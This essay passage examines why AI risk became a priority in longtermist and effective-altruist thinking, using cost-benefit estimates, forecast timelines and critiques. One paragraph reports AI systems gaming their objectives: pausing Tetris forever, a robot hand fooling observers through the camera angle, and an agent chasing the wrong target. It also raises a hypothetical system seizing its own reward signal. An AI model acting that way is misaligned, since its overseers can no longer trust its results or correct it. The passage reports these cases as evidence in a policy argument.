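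Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the far future. This is plausible if most of the useful measures are cheap. On the earlier estimate, each one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction is worth about $3 billion to living Americans, so the two policies differ only over measures that cost more than that for the same reduction. Refuges are the main exception, because they save few living people. Shulman and Thornley suggest that people who care most about the far future make the case for refuges to the public, and that governments fund refuges once living people are willing to pay for them. They want these advocates to commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics.

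The best-known public appeals are compatible with this narrower reasoning. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be made a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement doesn't include a reason why extinction is bad, so someone concerned about the eight billion people now alive could sign it as readily as someone concerned about 10¹⁶ future lives. Readers therefore can't tell from the signatures which of these the signatories had in mind.

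In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn of a threat to everyone alive. The argument for preventing such a threat doesn't require a theory about people who don't exist yet, and Yudkowsky had already told Beckstead in 2013 that his case did not depend only on astronomical waste. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace AI development. When he advised Open Philanthropy in 2015, he suggested that one of the most serious and least studied risks was that countries might fear each other's progress in AI, which could upset nuclear deterrence. That would also mostly endanger people who are already alive.

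### Values, forecasts or the behaviour of AI

One explanation for the priority given to AI is that Bostrom and others persuaded people to care about the far future. Others are that forecasters began to expect advanced AI sooner and that AI systems began to behave in worrying ways. The dates of these changes help to separate the explanations.

| Year | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | MIRI | Smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the century, if not sooner |
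| 2016 | Karnofsky | At least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years |
| 2020 | Ord | A 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 |
| 2022 | Survey of machine learning researchers | A 50 percent chance by 2059 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers |
| 2025 | MacAskill | Human-level AI within three to five years is a serious possibility |

The forecasts concern different things, and Ord's is no shorter than MIRI's. Short forecasts therefore can't explain why MIRI worked on AI, or why Ord ranked it above every other danger in 2020. In those years, the case for working on AI depended more on the value of the future. If dangerous AI arrived in 60 years, a person of today's median age, a little over 30, would be past 90, so most of the people in danger would be young or not yet born.

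If advanced AI arrives in five or ten years, nearly all the people it endangers are already alive, and the risk to them is enough reason to work on AI safety. Shorter forecasts have made arguments about the far future less necessary, which may be one reason people now make them less often.

MacAskill's case is close to a test of which explanation matters, because his values changed much less than his forecasts. In 2021 he and Greaves argued that effects on the far future matter most, but he doubted that the present was an especially important time. He thought steady long-run trends were a better guide than detailed arguments about a coming explosion of technology. He later compared how well the two approaches had predicted the coronavirus, solar power and progress in AI, and turned to AI only after deciding that the detailed arguments had done better. Karnofsky's change in 2016 also followed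 new views about timing and about what researchers could do. Concern for the future seems to have given both of them a reason to look for very large risks, and evidence about AI a reason to choose that one.

The behaviour of existing AI systems mattered to these arguments later. Shulman and Thornley list systems that earned high scores in ways their designers had not intended. One paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. A robot hand used the camera angle to make people believe it was completing a task. Another system, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. Researchers reported most of these examples after 2016. Karnofsky's system that might seize control of its own reward signal was a possible future one, and he said that the risks did not apply to the AI of the time.

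### Whether the arguments distorted priorities

The best-supported complaint is that the field neglected the use of AI for war, surveillance and social control. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not focused on these risks, and that they seemed potentially as important as losing control of an AI. People who count only extinction have a reason for this neglect, because a dictator with advanced AI would leave most people alive. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe doesn't justify it, because that definition includes permanent tyranny.

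Beckstead (2015) made a related criticism of his former colleagues. *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* associates MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute with the view that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so only extinction matters much for the far future. Beckstead thought recovery was likely but uncertain, because nobody understands well what caused the progress of recent centuries and no comparable disaster has tested humanity's ability to recover. Disasters that kill hundreds of millions are also far more likely than extinction. He combined the chance of such a disaster with the chance of not recovering from it, and guessed that these disasters threaten humanity's prospects about as much as direct extinction does.

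Beckstead allowed that AI might be an exception. Muehlhauser had argued that some people would probably survive a nuclear war or an engineered virus, in bunkers if necessary, while a superintelligence could find and kill them. That gives someone who cares only about extinction a reason to rank AI above other dangers. But Beckstead thought that deliberate misuse of advanced AI was arguably more likely than extinction by an AI with the wrong goals, so even with AI he did not favour ignoring the lesser disasters.

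Karnofsky made a broader objection in 2014. He thought that people who took solid opportunities to do good had a better record than people who acted on uncertain arguments about where the greatest value lay, even judged by their effect on the far future. One of his examples of progress by people with more immediate aims is the steam engine. He inferred that even someone who fully accepts *Astronomical Waste* has good reason to consider ordinary charity. When he chose AI two years later, he described it as a risk worth taking, and he worried that his advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber".

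To test his views, his team asked 35 AI researchers to talk and spoke with 25 of them. They met fewer strong skeptics than they expected, but a few prominent researchers who they thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk, so the 25 were probably less skeptical than the field as a whole.

Other critics think the arguments draw attention away from people AI already harms. In March 2023 an open letter called on companies to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers, which they traced to longtermism, and ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

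Shulman and Thornley's calculation partly answers this, because catastrophe is still a large danger to living people when the future is given no weight. The result depends on the estimate for AI, which they call the most speculative of the three. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were about 2 percent a century, their method implies that AI would kill about as many Americans in expectation as car accidents do. A critic who thinks the chance is far lower can consistently give present harms priority, but one who accepts Ord's 10 percent needs another reason to do so, such as doubt that the proposed work would lower the risk.
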